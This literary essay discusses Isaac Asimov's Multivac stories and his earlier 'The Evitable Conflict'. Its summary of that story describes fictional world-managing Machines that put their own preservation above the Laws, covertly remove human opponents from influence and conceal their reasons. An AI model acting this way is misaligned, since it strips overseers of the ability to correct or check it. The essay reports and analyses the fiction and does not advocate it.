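# Multivac in Isaac Asimov's stories: the computer that manages the world

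## What Multivac is and when the stories appeared

Multivac is a giant computer in more than a dozen short stories that the American writer Isaac Asimov published between 1955 and 1983. In most of them it answers people's questions. In some it also runs elections, the economy or crime prevention. Its size, powers and fate change from story to story.

Asimov (1920–1992) came to the United States from Russia at age three. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Asimov, Isaac*, he discovered science fiction in the magazines his father sold in a candy store. He took a doctorate in chemistry in 1948, taught biochemistry at Boston University's medical school from 1949, and gave up teaching in 1958 to write full time. Boston University's *Why Isaac Asimov Still Speaks to Us Today* credits him with more than 500 books, most of them nonfiction. By 1955 he was known for two series, one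 about the fall of a galactic empire (*Foundation*) and one about robots.

### Computers in 1955 and the name "Multivac"

*Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?* (Bochannek, 2012) describes UNIVAC, the Universal Automatic Computer from the typewriter maker Remington Rand, as arguably the first computer to become a household name. CBS used one to forecast the presidential race on election night in 1952, when the country had fewer than ten large electronic computers. Viewers saw a mock-up console in New York, while the real machine was in Philadelphia. Most people expected a close contest, but early in the evening the program put the odds on Eisenhower at 100 to 1. After midnight, a company representative told the audience that "we should have had the nerve enough to believe the machine". NBC had its own computer, the Monrobot (Computer History Museum, *Election Night 1952*, 2024).

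Three years later computers were less rare but still remote from ordinary life. The March 1955 issue of the trade magazine *Computers and Automation* reported that about 2,500 IBM machines were in use at the end of 1954, counting both large computers and small punched-card calculators, along with about 175 machines from all other makers. The September issue described the new IBM 702, a "giant brain" according to one caption. It had separate units for tape, cards, printing and storage around an operator's console, with a fast memory of 10,000 characters, and it could work out the pay of 8,000 employees in 24 minutes. Specialists had to break every problem down into coded steps before such a machine could work on it.

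Both of those issues also contained a Multivac story. About twenty pages after the story in the March issue was an article in which Hans Schroeder proposed that computers take over part of the work of government, such as setting tax rates, tariffs and farm price supports. He imagined people in the year 2000 laughing at the idea of debating a budget: "Why, then, don't they vote on the date of the next full moon?" So in 1955 a trade magazine was publishing the idea of a computer that manages a country's affairs as a proposal as well as in fiction.

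Asimov got the name "Multivac" by misreading "Univac". Hamilton (2011), in *Univac*, a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quotes a 1973 book in which Asimov wrote that he "chose to consider" the word as "Uni-vac", meaning one vacuum tube (a glass switching element in early computers). A machine with many tubes would then be a "Multi-vac". UNIVAC in fact had about 5,200 tubes. In his 1979 autobiography, Asimov instead described the misreading as a mistake he had made without thinking. The 1973 passage also wrongly expands UNIVAC, which was digital, as "Universal *Analog* Computer". The same confusion may explain why the "AC" at the end of the computers' names in "The Last Question" stands for "analog computer".

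The tubes also explain Multivac's size. In his 1986 collection *Robot Dreams*, Asimov recalled that he could picture a larger computer only by imagining "more and more vacuum tubes heaved into it". That is why technicians in the early stories walk along corridors inside Multivac and eat sandwiches there. One contributor to the mailing-list thread remembered walking around inside a real computer, the UNIVAC that Harvard received in 1956.

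### The stories in order

| Date | Story | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| March 1955 | "Question" | Two technicians inside Multivac argue over whether it can think. |
| August 1955 | "Franchise" | Multivac questions one citizen, and that replaces the national vote. |
| 1956 | "Someday" | Two boys tinker with an old storytelling machine. |
| November 1956 | "The Last Question" | People ask Multivac and its successors whether the universe has to run down. |
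| 1956 | "Jokester" | A scientist feeds Multivac jokes to find out where jokes come from. |
| 1958 | "All the Troubles of the World" | The computer that forecasts every crime wants to die. |
| 1959 | "Anniversary" | Survivors of a spaceship wreck consult Multivac about an old puzzle. |
| 1961 | "The Machine That Won the War" | Three officials confess how little Multivac had to do with the victory. |
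| 1962 | "My Son, the Physicist" | A scientist's mother solves a problem in long-distance communication. |
| 1968 | "Key Item" | Engineers look for the reason Multivac has stopped answering. |
| January 1975 | "The Life and Times of Multivac" | A man sets out to free what is left of humanity from Multivac's care. |
| 1975 | "Point of View" | A boy suggests to his father why Multivac's answers keep changing. |
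| 1977 | "True Love" | A program within Multivac searches for its programmer's ideal woman. |
| 1979 | "It Is Coming" | People rely on Multivac as something approaches Earth from space. |
| 1983 | "Potential" | Researchers use Multivac to look for telepathy in human genes. |

There is no agreed list of Multivac stories. Telltale Books' *The Life and Times of Multivac* has ten titles, and the fan-written Asimov Wiki counts about twenty without a clear rule for what qualifies. Five of the fifteen above are missing from the list of ten, four of them probably because Multivac's role is limited. "Someday" and "My Son, the Physicist" do little more than mention it, in "Anniversary" it is a reference service that the characters consult, and "True Love" is narrated by a program that is only one part of the Multivac system. The fifth, "Question", is about Multivac throughout, but was probably left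 out because Asimov withdrew it. According to Asimov Reviews, the writer Robert Sherman Townes, who had earlier published a story with the same dramatic ending, wrote to Asimov after seeing a 1957 reprint. Asimov found that he owned an anthology containing Townes's story.

The stories also don't form one consistent history. In "Question", Multivac is half a mile long, a quarter of a mile thick and five floors high, and it can talk in ten languages. In "Franchise", later the same year, the public believes it is half a mile long and three floors high. It lies underground at a secret site, and its questions arrive on slips of punctured foil that a second machine turns into words. In a 1958 story, it fills Washington. In the 1975 story, which Creative Computing (1976) reprinted, it has "no particular home any longer" and exists as a worldwide web of wire, optical fiber and microwave links.

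The story "Franchise" changed between printings. *Computers and Automation* printed a cut version with a dozen voters instead of one. According to a later correction in that magazine, the longer version had appeared in the magazine *If* in August 1955.

Fans have tried to fit the stories into a single history. The Asimov Wiki places the start of Multivac production in the 1990s, after a third world war. But "The Last Question" follows Multivac's successors across trillions of years, while "The Life and Times of Multivac" ends with people destroying the machine on a nearly empty Earth. These are hard to reconcile as futures of the same computer. It makes more sense to read "Multivac" as the name Asimov gave to whatever very large computer a plot needed, so a change from one story to the next is, by itself, weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

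### The Machines and the Three Laws

Asimov wrote about a world-managing computer before he had the name Multivac. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in his collection *I, Robot*, computers called the Machines manage the world. They are robots in the sense that matters most in his fiction, because they obey the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two Laws. Asimov worked the Laws out in the early 1940s with John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*, and each man gave the other the credit. The Laws let Asimov write about robots as engineered products with built-in safeguards, at a time when the magazines were full of stories about robot monsters.

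"The Evitable Conflict" takes place in 2052, under a world federation. (*Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* (2025) sets Asimov's work from the years when he wrote the story beside the founding of the United Nations.) Four Machines, one each for the East, the Tropics, Europe and the North, work out what the world's industries should produce and where. People follow them voluntarily because it is plainly the wisest course, and unemployment, famine and war have ended. Nobody can check the Machines' work, because engineers used each artificial brain to design a more complicated one, and the Machines came out of the tenth such step.

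Then small things start to go wrong. There is a surplus of 20,000 tons of steel, a canal in Mexico is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine falls short, and a food plant in China lays off workers. In the East, waste has risen from about a thousandth of one percent of turnover to just under a tenth. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, has asked a Machine about the steel error and received the reply "The matter admits of no explanation."

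Byerley rules out a malfunction because the Machines correct their own circuits. False data is nearly impossible, since they reject any figure that conflicts with the other information they hold. The remaining explanation is that people receive correct instructions and ignore them. He finds that several of the managers behind the failures belong to an anti-Machine group, the Society for Humanity, and he wants to outlaw it.

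Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist he has asked for advice, tells him that the plan will fail because disobedience does not work either. Every departure from a Machine's instructions becomes data for the next problem. If a Machine knows that an executive tends to deviate by a certain amount in a certain direction, it can bias its instructions the other way, and his disobedience then produces the right result. So if things have gone badly for the Society's members, the Machines intended that outcome.

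She bases her explanation on the First Law. Because the Machines serve all of humanity, the Law forbids harm to humanity as a whole. Economic disruption does the most harm, and its most likely cause is the destruction of the Machines. They therefore have to protect themselves first, which in effect moves self-preservation from the lowest of the three Laws to the highest. They protect themselves by easing their opponents out of positions of influence. The manager of an iodine plant loses his factory and gets a lesser job, the canal's engineer resigns, and the mercury company sells out to local owners. The Machines do no more harm than necessary, and they don't explain their actions because the truth would hurt human pride.

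Calvin admits that this is a guess, "based on a lifetime's experience with robots". Byerley would have trouble testing it, since anything he did would pass through an economy that the Machines control. He objects that, if she is right, mankind has lost its say in its future. She replies that it never had one, because climate, war and economic forces that nobody understood had always determined that future. When he calls this horrible, she answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!" She expresses no doubt beyond that "perhaps", and in her last speech of the book she describes robots as standing "between mankind and destruction".

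Multivac takes over much of the Machines' work in the later stories, but Asimov does not carry the Laws over. "Question" describes Multivac's tubes, relays and circuits in detail but never mentions the Laws. Neither do "Franchise", "The Last Question" and "All the Troubles of the World", and the Laws seem to play no part in the slighter pieces. The closest parallel is in the 1975 story, where a woman tells the hero that Multivac "will protect you against physical harm". That is roughly half of the First Law, but she presents it as a fact about how Multivac behaves, not as a built-in rule. Creative Computing's *The Life and Times of Multivac* (1976) also gives the computer "millions of robots at its command", and a reader who knows *I, Robot* may well assume that those robots have the Laws.

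Calvin's whole case rests on inferring the Machines' good intentions from the First Law, while a reader of the Multivac stories has to judge the computer by what it does. Calvin also says that the Machines "lack personality" because their work is so specialized, but Multivac has wishes of its own in several of the later stories.

### The order of the three main stories

"The Last Question," in which the computer outlasts the stars, came first. It appeared in the November 1956 issue of *Science Fiction Quarterly*, although Asimov misremembered the year as 1957 in his introduction to *Robot Dreams*. "All the Troubles of the World," in which the computer wants to die, followed about a year and a half later, in 1958. "The Life and Times of Multivac" appeared in *The New York Times* on January 5, 1975.

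Seventeen years passed between the second story and the third, and Asimov wrote little fiction for most of that time. He said around 1960 that he "had written no science fiction to speak of since Sputnik", the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. He had turned to popular science instead. Only four Multivac stories appeared in those years, all short: "Anniversary", "The Machine That Won the War", "My Son, the Physicist" and "Key Item".

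## Stories in which people still steer the machine: "Franchise", "Jokester" and "The Machine That Won the War"

In these three stories, people supply Multivac's data, choose its questions, and turn its output into answers that others can use. At each of these steps, a person can improve the result or ruin it.

"Franchise" (1955), set during the presidential election of November 2008, leaves people the least to do. The story explains, in a passage quoted by an essay in The Forward, that Multivac already has most of the information it needs and only has to "check certain imponderable attitudes of mind". To do this, it questions a single citizen, Norman Muller of Bloomington, Indiana. He can't legally decline, and he worries that people will blame him if the election turns out badly. He answers questions for three hours and afterwards remembers only one, about the price of eggs, which he didn't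 know. Multivac combines his answers with its existing data and computes the result. "No one actually needs to vote," notes Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013), and even Muller never picks a candidate. He can't steer the result because he can't tell how any of his answers affects it. He still ends up proud, and in the closing line the citizens have exercised their "free, untrammeled franchise" through him. Asimov Reviews thinks the story reflects Asimov's belief that a properly programmed computer can look after people's future better than they can. Asimov may well have believed this, but the closing line sounds more like a joke at Muller's expense.

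### The Grand Masters and their questions

In Asimov's "Jokester", from December 1956, Multivac is ten miles long and could answer all of humanity's problems, but only if people ask it meaningful questions. Such questions have become hard to find because, as knowledge piles up faster and faster, it gets harder to tell which ones would lead anywhere. Reason alone isn't enough to find them. It takes a rare intuition, like that of a chess grand master who sees the best move among quadrillions of patterns in minutes. Asimov calls the people who have this intuition Grand Masters. There are about twelve in the world, and only one or two come along in a generation.

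Grand Masters rarely know why a question matters, which makes them hard to supervise. In "Jokester", a Grand Master named Noel Meyerhof has started telling jokes to Multivac. Timothy Whistler, a senior analyst, walks in on him and fears he is having a breakdown. Meyerhof is lonely, and jokes are his only way of getting his colleagues to accept him. Whistler thinks Meyerhof is afraid of running out of jokes and wants the computer to produce new ones.

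Whistler takes the problem to Abram Trask, the government official responsible for computers. Trask cannot discipline a Grand Master or make one explain himself, and neither he nor Whistler is equipped to judge whether a question is worth asking. After talking to Meyerhof, Trask decides the project is odd but legitimate. He tells Whistler that science has already dealt with the sensible questions, so "the only meaningful questions left are the ridiculous ones".

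Meyerhof wants to know where jokes come from. He has told hundreds, perhaps thousands, but never made one up. Neither did the people he heard them from, and he has never met anyone who claimed to have invented one. The jokes are also old enough to deal with seasickness, which is easy to prevent in his century, and fortune-telling weighing machines, which survive only in antique shops. People do invent puns, but listeners groan at them, and groan loudest at the best ones. Meyerhof has read Multivac most of the books on humor he knows, followed by a selection of jokes. He therefore controls much of the data as well as the question, though he can't say how he selected the jokes, except that they "felt like the right ones".

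Multivac's answer comes out as a pattern of dots on a spool. The machinery that converts words into symbols already makes up most of its bulk, and it would have to be at least four times as large to convert its answers back into words. Analysts translate the answers instead, except in routine cases. Whistler compares Multivac to the priestess at Delphi, who gave the ancient Greeks obscure prophecies, but adds that "we have translators."

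Whistler works for more than an hour, helped by assistants and smaller computers, and then offers an unofficial answer, since the complete analysis will take longer. An extraterrestrial intelligence composed the original jokes and placed them in selected human minds, so that no one is aware of having made one up. All later jokes are variations on those. The only purpose that fits the data is to study human psychology by watching how people react to jokes, much as people study rats in a maze. Whistler guesses that the aliens also cancel out laughter at spontaneous jokes, which would confuse their results, and that this is why nobody laughs at puns.

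Meyerhof has also asked how learning the first answer will affect the human race. After another hour, Whistler has the reply. Once even one person knows about the method, it no longer works as an objective test, so the experiment ends immediately. Meyerhof has been trying for five minutes to think of a joke and can't, and he is certain he wouldn't laugh at one in a book either. Trask concludes that nobody will ever laugh again.

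In "Jokester", people lose their sense of humor because a Grand Master asked a good question about it. By Multivac's reasoning, the experiment ended because a human found out about it, and Multivac's own calculation did no damage. Whistler was the first to find out, when he translated the dots.

Asimov probably means Multivac's answer to be true. Trask reflects that in fifty years nobody who doubted a Grand Master and Multivac together has turned out to be right, and in the last sentence the men feel the world shrink to the size of a rat cage. A skeptical reader still has some room for doubt, because the three men rely on one analyst's unofficial translation, and their evidence that humor is gone is that they can't think of a joke for a few minutes just after a bad shock.

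Asimov Reviews suggests that "Jokester" could almost be a satire on the religion of science, with scientists as the priests and Grand Masters as the people nobody may question. Whistler's remark about Delphi supports this. It is a strange satire, though, because the high priest is right and his being right causes the harm.

### Three confessions after a war

"The Machine That Won the War", published in October 1961, is set just after Earth's victory over the Denebians, an enemy from another star. The public is cheering for Multivac, which is idle for the first time in a decade, and three men have gone down into its underground corridors to escape the celebrations. Lamar Swift, the head of the Solar Federation, made the wartime decisions. John Henderson, the Chief Programmer, supplied Multivac's data, and Max Jablonsky, the Chief Interpreter, worked out what its results meant. When Swift credits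 Multivac with the victory, Henderson can't bear his guilt any longer and says the machine had nothing to do with it.

Henderson confesses to falsifying the input. A hundred smaller computers on Earth, the Moon, Mars and Titan sent him figures on production, resources and manpower, but in the second half of the war these became worthless because civilian and military leaders hid bad news and exaggerated good news to protect their reputations. After the Denebians destroyed a device called the Spy-warp, there was no reliable information about them either. Henderson told nobody because he expected Swift to disbelieve and replace him, and because he thought the whole war effort depended on faith in Multivac.

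So he "corrected" the data by intuition. At first he changed only obvious impossibilities. When nothing terrible happened he became bolder, and by the end he was writing out whatever figures seemed necessary. He even had an annex of Multivac prepare some of them, using a private program with biases he had chosen.

Jablonsky isn't shocked. Three times he received reports that someone was using the annex without permission, and he ignored them because he had already stopped trusting the computer. In the last years of the war his technicians were away tending computers on a thousand devices in space, leaving him with youngsters he couldn't trust and veterans whose knowledge was out of date. He also doubted the new solid-state components, because the department that made them was just as short of good people. Even perfect data would have produced unreliable results, so he adjusted the output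 by intuition, as Henderson had adjusted the input.

That leaves Swift, who observes that he was receiving "a man-made interpretation of man-made data". He is relieved, because he never relied much on the reports. He says he couldn't be certain that Multivac said what it seemed to say, or that it meant what it said. He tells them he used a much older computer instead. Then he takes out a coin, flips it, covers it with his hand and asks them to call heads or tails.

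Summaries tend to exaggerate this last confession. According to Literariness' *Analysis of Isaac Asimov's The Machine That Won the War* (2021), Swift makes his decisions about the war by flipping a coin. In the story, he says he used the coin whenever he had "a particularly hard decision to make". He doesn't say how he made the easier ones, and "not placing too much reliance" on Multivac's reports is different from ignoring them. The reports may therefore have influenced the easier decisions, although by then they were largely the guesswork of two men.

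Henderson himself makes the best case for giving Multivac some credit, which is that it helped morale. The Denebians had nothing like it, and people kept going because they were sure it would foresee every enemy move. It could have this effect without working, as long as people believed in it. Other computers may have done more. Jablonsky's missing technicians were in space looking after some of them, and he never says those computers were unreliable.

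Asimov doesn't explain how Earth won. A coin toss carries no information about the Denebians, so the hardest choices came down to luck. The two men's intuition may have helped with the rest, but there is no way to tell. In "Jokester", intuition is a rare gift with a fifty-year record of success. Henderson, by contrast, is an official under pressure, and his only sign that his figures were any good is that no disaster followed.

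Critics have mostly written about what the confessions reveal about the men. Interesting Literature's *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov's 'The Machine That Won the War'* (2023) argues that trusting the coin is the same as trusting Multivac, because both are ways to avoid personal responsibility for hard decisions. Swift comes close to admitting this when he calls the responsibility unbearable, says that not even Multivac could relieve him of it, and praises the coin for lifting "the load of decision" more efficiently.

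This fits Swift better than the other two. Henderson and Jablonsky took on decisions that nobody had given them, which Jablonsky says was agony for both. Literariness argues that the story uses guilt and the urge to confess to expose human arrogance, which is a fair description of Henderson. But some of their misery came from keeping secrets. As Jablonsky points out, each could have spared the other by speaking up, since Henderson was feeding false data into a machine that didn't work properly anyway.

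### Why nobody noticed

The Machines in Asimov's earlier story "The Evitable Conflict" check figures against their other data and allow for each executive's habits of disobedience. Neither safeguard would have helped Multivac much in "The Machine That Won the War" (1961). Henderson controlled everything that went into Multivac and "juggled" the figures until they looked right, so it had little accurate information to check a false figure against. Any news of what Swift had actually done would presumably have passed through Henderson as well, and because Swift made his decisions by flipping a coin, he had no consistent tendency for a computer to learn.

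People had no better chance of noticing. Jablonsky protests that the final report "was always plain enough", which is probably true because he had adjusted it himself. Swift's suspicion was correct, but the report couldn't have shown him whether the fault lay in the data, the machine or the interpretation.

"Jokester" has a similar weakness, although nobody in it is dishonest. Meyerhof can choose a question but needs Whistler to read the answer, and Whistler can't judge the question. Trask, who is responsible to the government for all of this, can't choose the question or read the answer. If Whistler had mistranslated the answer, the other two could not have caught the mistake that afternoon.

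The choice of question matters most in "Jokester", where Meyerhof uses it to direct Multivac toward a subject of his own choosing. It hardly comes up in "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), because everyone knows that the questions in a war are where to strike and when to wait. In "Franchise" Multivac asks the questions itself, which is a large part of why Muller has so little influence. He can only answer, and he has to guess what the computer is looking for.

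### A weaker Multivac in 1961

Multivac is less powerful in "The Machine That Won the War" (1961) than in the 1958 story in which it predicts crimes and wants to die, so its power doesn't grow steadily in order of publication. It doesn't seem to grow steadily in order of when the stories take place either. The 1961 story has an interstellar war and computers as far away as Titan, while the 1958 story is about the management of Earth, so the weaker Multivac seems to belong to the later period. It also has more modern hardware, with solid-state components where the Multivac of "Jokester" has banks of relays.

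One possible answer is that Multivac was a powerful machine but the war had worn it out. Jablonsky complains only about the war's last years, Henderson remembers the early ones as exhilarating, and the narrator expects the computer to be busy again soon with peacetime needs.

That is reasonable, but it makes Multivac's power depend on its staff and its spare parts. Multivac depends on them in Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958) too. The story opens with an army of civil servants feeding Multivac data and another interpreting its answers. Engineers patrol its interior, and mines and factories supply its spare parts. In "The Machine That Won the War", published three years later, Multivac has largely the same needs, but Henderson has bad data, Jablonsky has lost his technicians, and the spare parts may be unreliable.

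The needs of the two plots explain this difference at least as well as a change of opinion does. A story about predicting crime requires a computer with good information about everyone. The 1961 story is a few pages of dialogue leading up to a coin toss, an ending that would have little effect if Multivac had worked. Multivac's powers had never risen steadily anyway. It settled a presidential election in "Franchise" (1955), but in "Jokester", published a year later, it depended on a dozen people to think of something worth asking.

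## "The Last Question" (1956): a computer that outlasts the people it serves

"The Last Question" has seven scenes spread over ten trillion years. In each of the first six, somebody asks a computer whether anything can stop or reverse the running down of the universe, and the computer replies that it doesn't have enough data. In the seventh, when nobody is left to ask, it works out the answer. The plots of "Jokester" and "The Machine That Won the War" depend on the people who feed Multivac its data and interpret its output, but in "The Last Question" such people appear only in the first scene.

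### Entropy and the question

Using energy doesn't destroy it but makes it less useful. Asimov (1962) gives the simplest case in his science essay *The Modern Demonology*. When a hot body touches a cold one, heat flows from the hot body to the cold one until both reach the same temperature. An engine can turn part of that flow into motion. Once the temperatures are equal, the flow stops and the engine can do nothing more, although all the energy is still there.

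Entropy measures how far this levelling has gone. It also measures disorder, because a system with its heat separated into hot and cold parts is more ordered than one that is lukewarm throughout. A Washington State University teaching page opens with Asimov's story and compares entropy to the mess in a workspace, which builds up during a job until it gets in the way of further work. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system (one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings) never falls. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Entropy* explains in less technical terms that some energy always ends up as low-grade heat.

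A refrigerator reduces the entropy inside it by using electricity from outside and warming the kitchen, so total entropy still rises. The universe has no outside to draw power from. In Asimov's second scene, a small girl asks why people can't put in a new power unit, as they do with her toy robot, and her father explains that the stars are the power units. When they have burned out and all temperatures are equal, nothing more can happen, a state physicists call the heat death of the universe.

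The question in the story is therefore about the total entropy of the universe. The first man to ask it wants to know whether mankind will one day be able to make the dead sun young again without spending energy. Asimov then restates this as how to "massively" decrease the "net amount of entropy of the universe".

### Seven scenes

On May 14, 2061, Earth stops burning coal and uranium and switches to sunlight, which a station one mile wide beams down from orbit. Multivac had helped design the ships that reached the Moon, Mars and Venus, and it also made this switch possible. A week later two of its attendants, Alexander Adell and Bertram Lupov, slip away from the celebrations with a bottle and hide in the underground rooms where parts of the machine are visible. Asimov used nearly the same opening five years later in "The Machine That Won the War".

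Multivac has miles of flashing panels, and it adjusts and corrects itself because no human could do so quickly or well enough. Adell and Lupov have only a vague idea of its layout, but they still feed it data, put questions into a form it can use and translate its answers. Adell says people now have all the energy they could use, forever. Lupov objects that the sun will burn out, and that switching to another star won't help. He compares Adell to a man who shelters from the rain under a tree and plans to move to another when the first is wet through. They bet five dollars, and Adell, "just drunk enough to try", asks Multivac. Its lights stop flashing and its relays stop clicking, which frightens both men. Then a teletype prints "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER", and by morning they have forgotten about it.

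The second scene takes place more than a thousand years later. Jerrodd, Jerrodine and their two daughters are emigrating to a planet called X-23 in a ship that a Microvac steers. The Microvac is a metal rod as long as the ship, and Jerrodd knows almost nothing about it except that it answers questions. In his father's youth each planet had a single computer, a Planetary AC, which covered a hundred square miles. Now a family can own a machine far more complicated than Multivac. When Jerrodd mentions that the stars will run down, the girls start to cry, and one of them wants him to ask the Microvac how to turn the stars on again. He does, but tells it to print the answer so that the girls won't hear it. The printed strip has the same five words. He tells the girls that the Microvac will take care of everything when the time comes, and then destroys the strip.

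By the third scene, about 20,000 years after the first, people are immortal and have almost filled the galaxy. VJ-23X and MQ-17J, who are about two hundred years old and look twenty, are preparing a report on overcrowding for the Galactic Council. The population doubles every ten years. MQ-17J calculates that people will fill a thousand galaxies in a hundred years, a million in a thousand years, and the known universe in ten thousand. His first figure is right, but the other two times are much too long. At that rate, people would fill a million galaxies in about two hundred years, and the hundred billion that VJ-23X has just mentioned in less than four hundred.

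The Galactic AC caused this problem by working out how to prevent old age and death, and MQ-17J complains that it has "undone all its other solutions". The computer is a thousand feet across and occupies its own small world. MQ-17J has never seen it and wonders whether he ever will, but he carries a two-inch cube that connects him to it. VJ-23X suggests, not quite seriously, that they ask it about reversing entropy. MQ-17J asks, and a voice from the cube gives the usual answer. They then go back to their report.

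In the fourth scene, people's bodies lie in suspension on their planets while their minds drift between galaxies. Two of these minds, Zee Prime and Dee Sub Wun, meet and ask the Universal AC where mankind began. It shows them the original galaxy and tells them that the original star is now a white dwarf, the small, dense remnant of a burned-out star. Zee Prime asks, "startled and without thinking", whether the people there died. They had received a new world in time, as always happens in such cases, and apparently nobody had needed to tell Zee Prime.

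People no longer help make the computer. Each Universal AC lasts at least a million years and designs its own successor. Zee Prime knows of only one person who has come close enough to sense it, and that person found a faint globe two feet across, with the rest in hyperspace, which lies outside ordinary space and which ships use for their jumps. Zee Prime is upset about the dead star and asks how to keep stars from dying. The answer now includes the words "as yet". He unhappily begins collecting hydrogen for a small star of his own.

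The fifth scene has a single human character, called Man, because the minds of a trillion trillion trillion bodies have merged. Machines look after the bodies. Nearly all the stars are white dwarfs. Crashing these together could make new stars, but only one for every thousand destroyed. The Cosmic AC, no part of which is in ordinary space, directs how Man uses the remaining energy. When it gives the usual answer, Man tells it to collect more data. It replies that it has been doing so for a hundred billion years. Man asks whether the problem might be insoluble, and the Cosmic AC says that no problem is insoluble "in all conceivable circumstances". It promises to keep working, and Man agrees to wait.

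In the sixth scene the stars go out, ten trillion years after the bet. Lupov had guessed one trillion. One after another, the human minds fuse with the computer, now called AC. The last mind pauses, looks at what is left of the last dark star, and asks whether AC can turn this chaos back into a universe. AC still lacks the data, and the mind fuses with it.

The seventh scene takes place after space and time have ended. AC has collected all the data there is but hasn't yet related it in every possible way. When it does, it learns how to reverse entropy. With no one left to tell, it decides to answer by demonstration. It plans the work step by step, then says "LET THERE BE LIGHT!" and there is light.

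### Less and less for people to do

With each scene, the computer becomes easier to question and people understand it less, but it never takes control from them by force or trickery. Adell can't follow its circuits but can still type a question in its symbols, while Jerrodd just asks. MQ-17J uses a pocket device without knowing much about the machine behind it. Zee Prime only has to think, and Man can't understand what the Cosmic AC is made of.

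The University of Liverpool published the story in an anthology whose introduction places it in a period when scientists and engineers were starting to think about centralizing computing resources internationally. That idea fits the single underground Multivac and the Galactic AC, but not the second scene, where a family is proud to own something like a personal computer. After that scene, Asimov goes back to one computer for everybody.

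It is also unclear how far the computer governs. In the third scene the Galactic Council still seems to be in charge, since two men are writing reports for it. By the fifth, the Cosmic AC directs the use of all remaining energy, and nobody mentions a council. In Asimov's earlier story "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines have human opponents and quietly remove them from positions of influence. AC never meets any opposition, so a reader can't tell how it would deal with people who refused its directions. The story is therefore weaker evidence that Asimov trusted such machines than its happy ending suggests.

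People become more serious about the question over time. They ask it first to settle a bet, then to calm two children, then almost as a joke, before Zee Prime asks it in distress. Only Man tells the computer to keep working on an answer, which it has already been doing for a hundred billion years.

### An answer with nobody to hear it

AC finds the answer too late for anyone who wanted to know, because the data is complete only when the universe has ended. Its earlier answers therefore appear to have been honest. Jerrodd, by contrast, lies to his daughters when he tells them that the computer will take care of everything when the time comes, although this turns out to be true.

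Asimov never explains how AC gets around the second law of thermodynamics, which has no apparent exception according to physics.info's *Energy and Entropy*. The story offers only the Cosmic AC's assertion that no problem is insoluble in all conceivable circumstances, which *Science Fiction Quarterly* also printed above the opening as a teaser. A generous reader could supply an argument that the story doesn't make. The law covers closed systems, and AC exists in hyperspace and is made of neither matter nor energy, so a universe that AC can act on may not be closed.

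Whether the final act serves humanity depends on whose question AC is answering. Zee Prime wanted to know how to keep the stars from dying, but they all died anyway. The little girl who wanted the stars turned on again gets what she asked for, but far too late for her. Adell asked whether *mankind* would be able to restore the sun, but AC does it, so Adell wins his bet only if AC counts as mankind by then.

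One sentence suggests that AC has people in mind. Asimov writes that there was no man to receive the answer, but that this didn't matter, because the demonstration "would take care of that, too". This probably means that a new universe will in time produce new people. If so, AC ends up serving people who don't exist yet. It could also be carrying out its last instruction after the reason for it has gone. It is hard to tell which, because in the last scene AC thinks only about the problem and how to demonstrate the answer.

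The ending echoes the Bible. "Let there be light" is God's first command in Genesis, "it came to pass" is a stock phrase of the older English translations, and AC broods over chaos much as the spirit of God moves over the waters. But AC first "organized the program", and the word "God" never appears in the story. The magazine printed "THE BEGINNING" after the last line, where readers would expect "THE END". Together with Lupov's remark that everything started with an "original cosmic explosion, whatever that was", this leaves open the possibility that our own universe began in the same way and that somebody will eventually build Multivac again. However, "THE BEGINNING" is missing from a later text of the story and may have been the editor's idea.

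### Is AC tired?

In the first scene Multivac is idling with "contented lazy clickings" and has "earned its vacation". This is the closest Asimov comes to giving it a mood, and it sounds like a joke about a machine that has just finished a big job. The later computers sound calm and don't complain. People ask AC to solve a problem in physics, rather than to take in their secrets and prevent their crimes as Multivac does in "All the Troubles of the World", where it wants to die.

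In the last scene, however, AC seems to be under an obligation that keeps it awake after everything else has ended. It has answered every question but the last, and until it answers that one too, it "might not release his consciousness", where "might not" means "was not allowed to". A reader who already knows the 1958 story could easily take this for weariness and a wish to rest, but AC never says that it wants to be released. When it finds the answer, and is presumably free to stop, it spends another "timeless interval" working out how best to use it.

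AC shows persistence, and perhaps something like a purpose of its own. The Cosmic AC kept collecting data, though the story shows no one telling it to. It may have treated a question that people asked casually, and mostly forgot, as a standing order.

### What happens to the people

In the merger, each body gives up its separate mind, which the narrator calls "somehow not a loss but a gain." On this reading, AC in the last scene is no longer just a machine. It contains every human mind, so mankind restores the stars after all and Adell wins his bet. Nobody forces people to merge. They have already given up their bodies and then their separate minds over a long period, and the last mind pauses to ask one more question. EncycloSearch's *The Last Question* includes what AC learned by fusing with humanity among the information AC uses to work out the answer. Asimov doesn't say this outright,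 but the order of events is consistent with it, since AC succeeds only after the last person has joined.

The other reading is that people disappear. The same sentence says they lose their identity, and "somehow" is weak support for the claim that this is a gain. Nobody who has merged ever speaks again to confirm it. Once the last mind is gone "only AC existed", and in the last scene there is "no man" to hear the answer. AC would have somebody to tell if the human minds had survived as people.

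In the fourth scene, each Universal AC builds a successor in which its own data and "individuality" are submerged. The old computers' data survives, but there is no sign that they go on having separate thoughts. People later join AC in much the same way, and the comparison makes their loss easier to see.

Asimov probably intended a fulfilment. The narrator says so directly, and the final line is triumphant. But he wrote the last scene as though humanity were over, perhaps because AC has to be alone for the ending to work. The best way to reconcile the two is to say that AC preserves what people knew and thought, but not the people themselves. Whether that is enough depends on what a reader values in a person, which Asimov addresses only with the word "gain".

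### Fredric Brown's "Answer"

Two years earlier, Fredric Brown had published "Answer", a much shorter story about a computer that becomes a god. According to Telltale Books' *Answer*, it first appeared in September 1954 in his collection *Angels and Spaceships*. In the story, engineers connect all the computers on ninety-six billion planets. Dwar Ev solders the last connection and throws the switch. Dwar Reyn then asks the machine whether there is a God, a question no single computer has been able to answer. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. Dwar Ev jumps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning from a clear sky kills him and fuses the switch shut.

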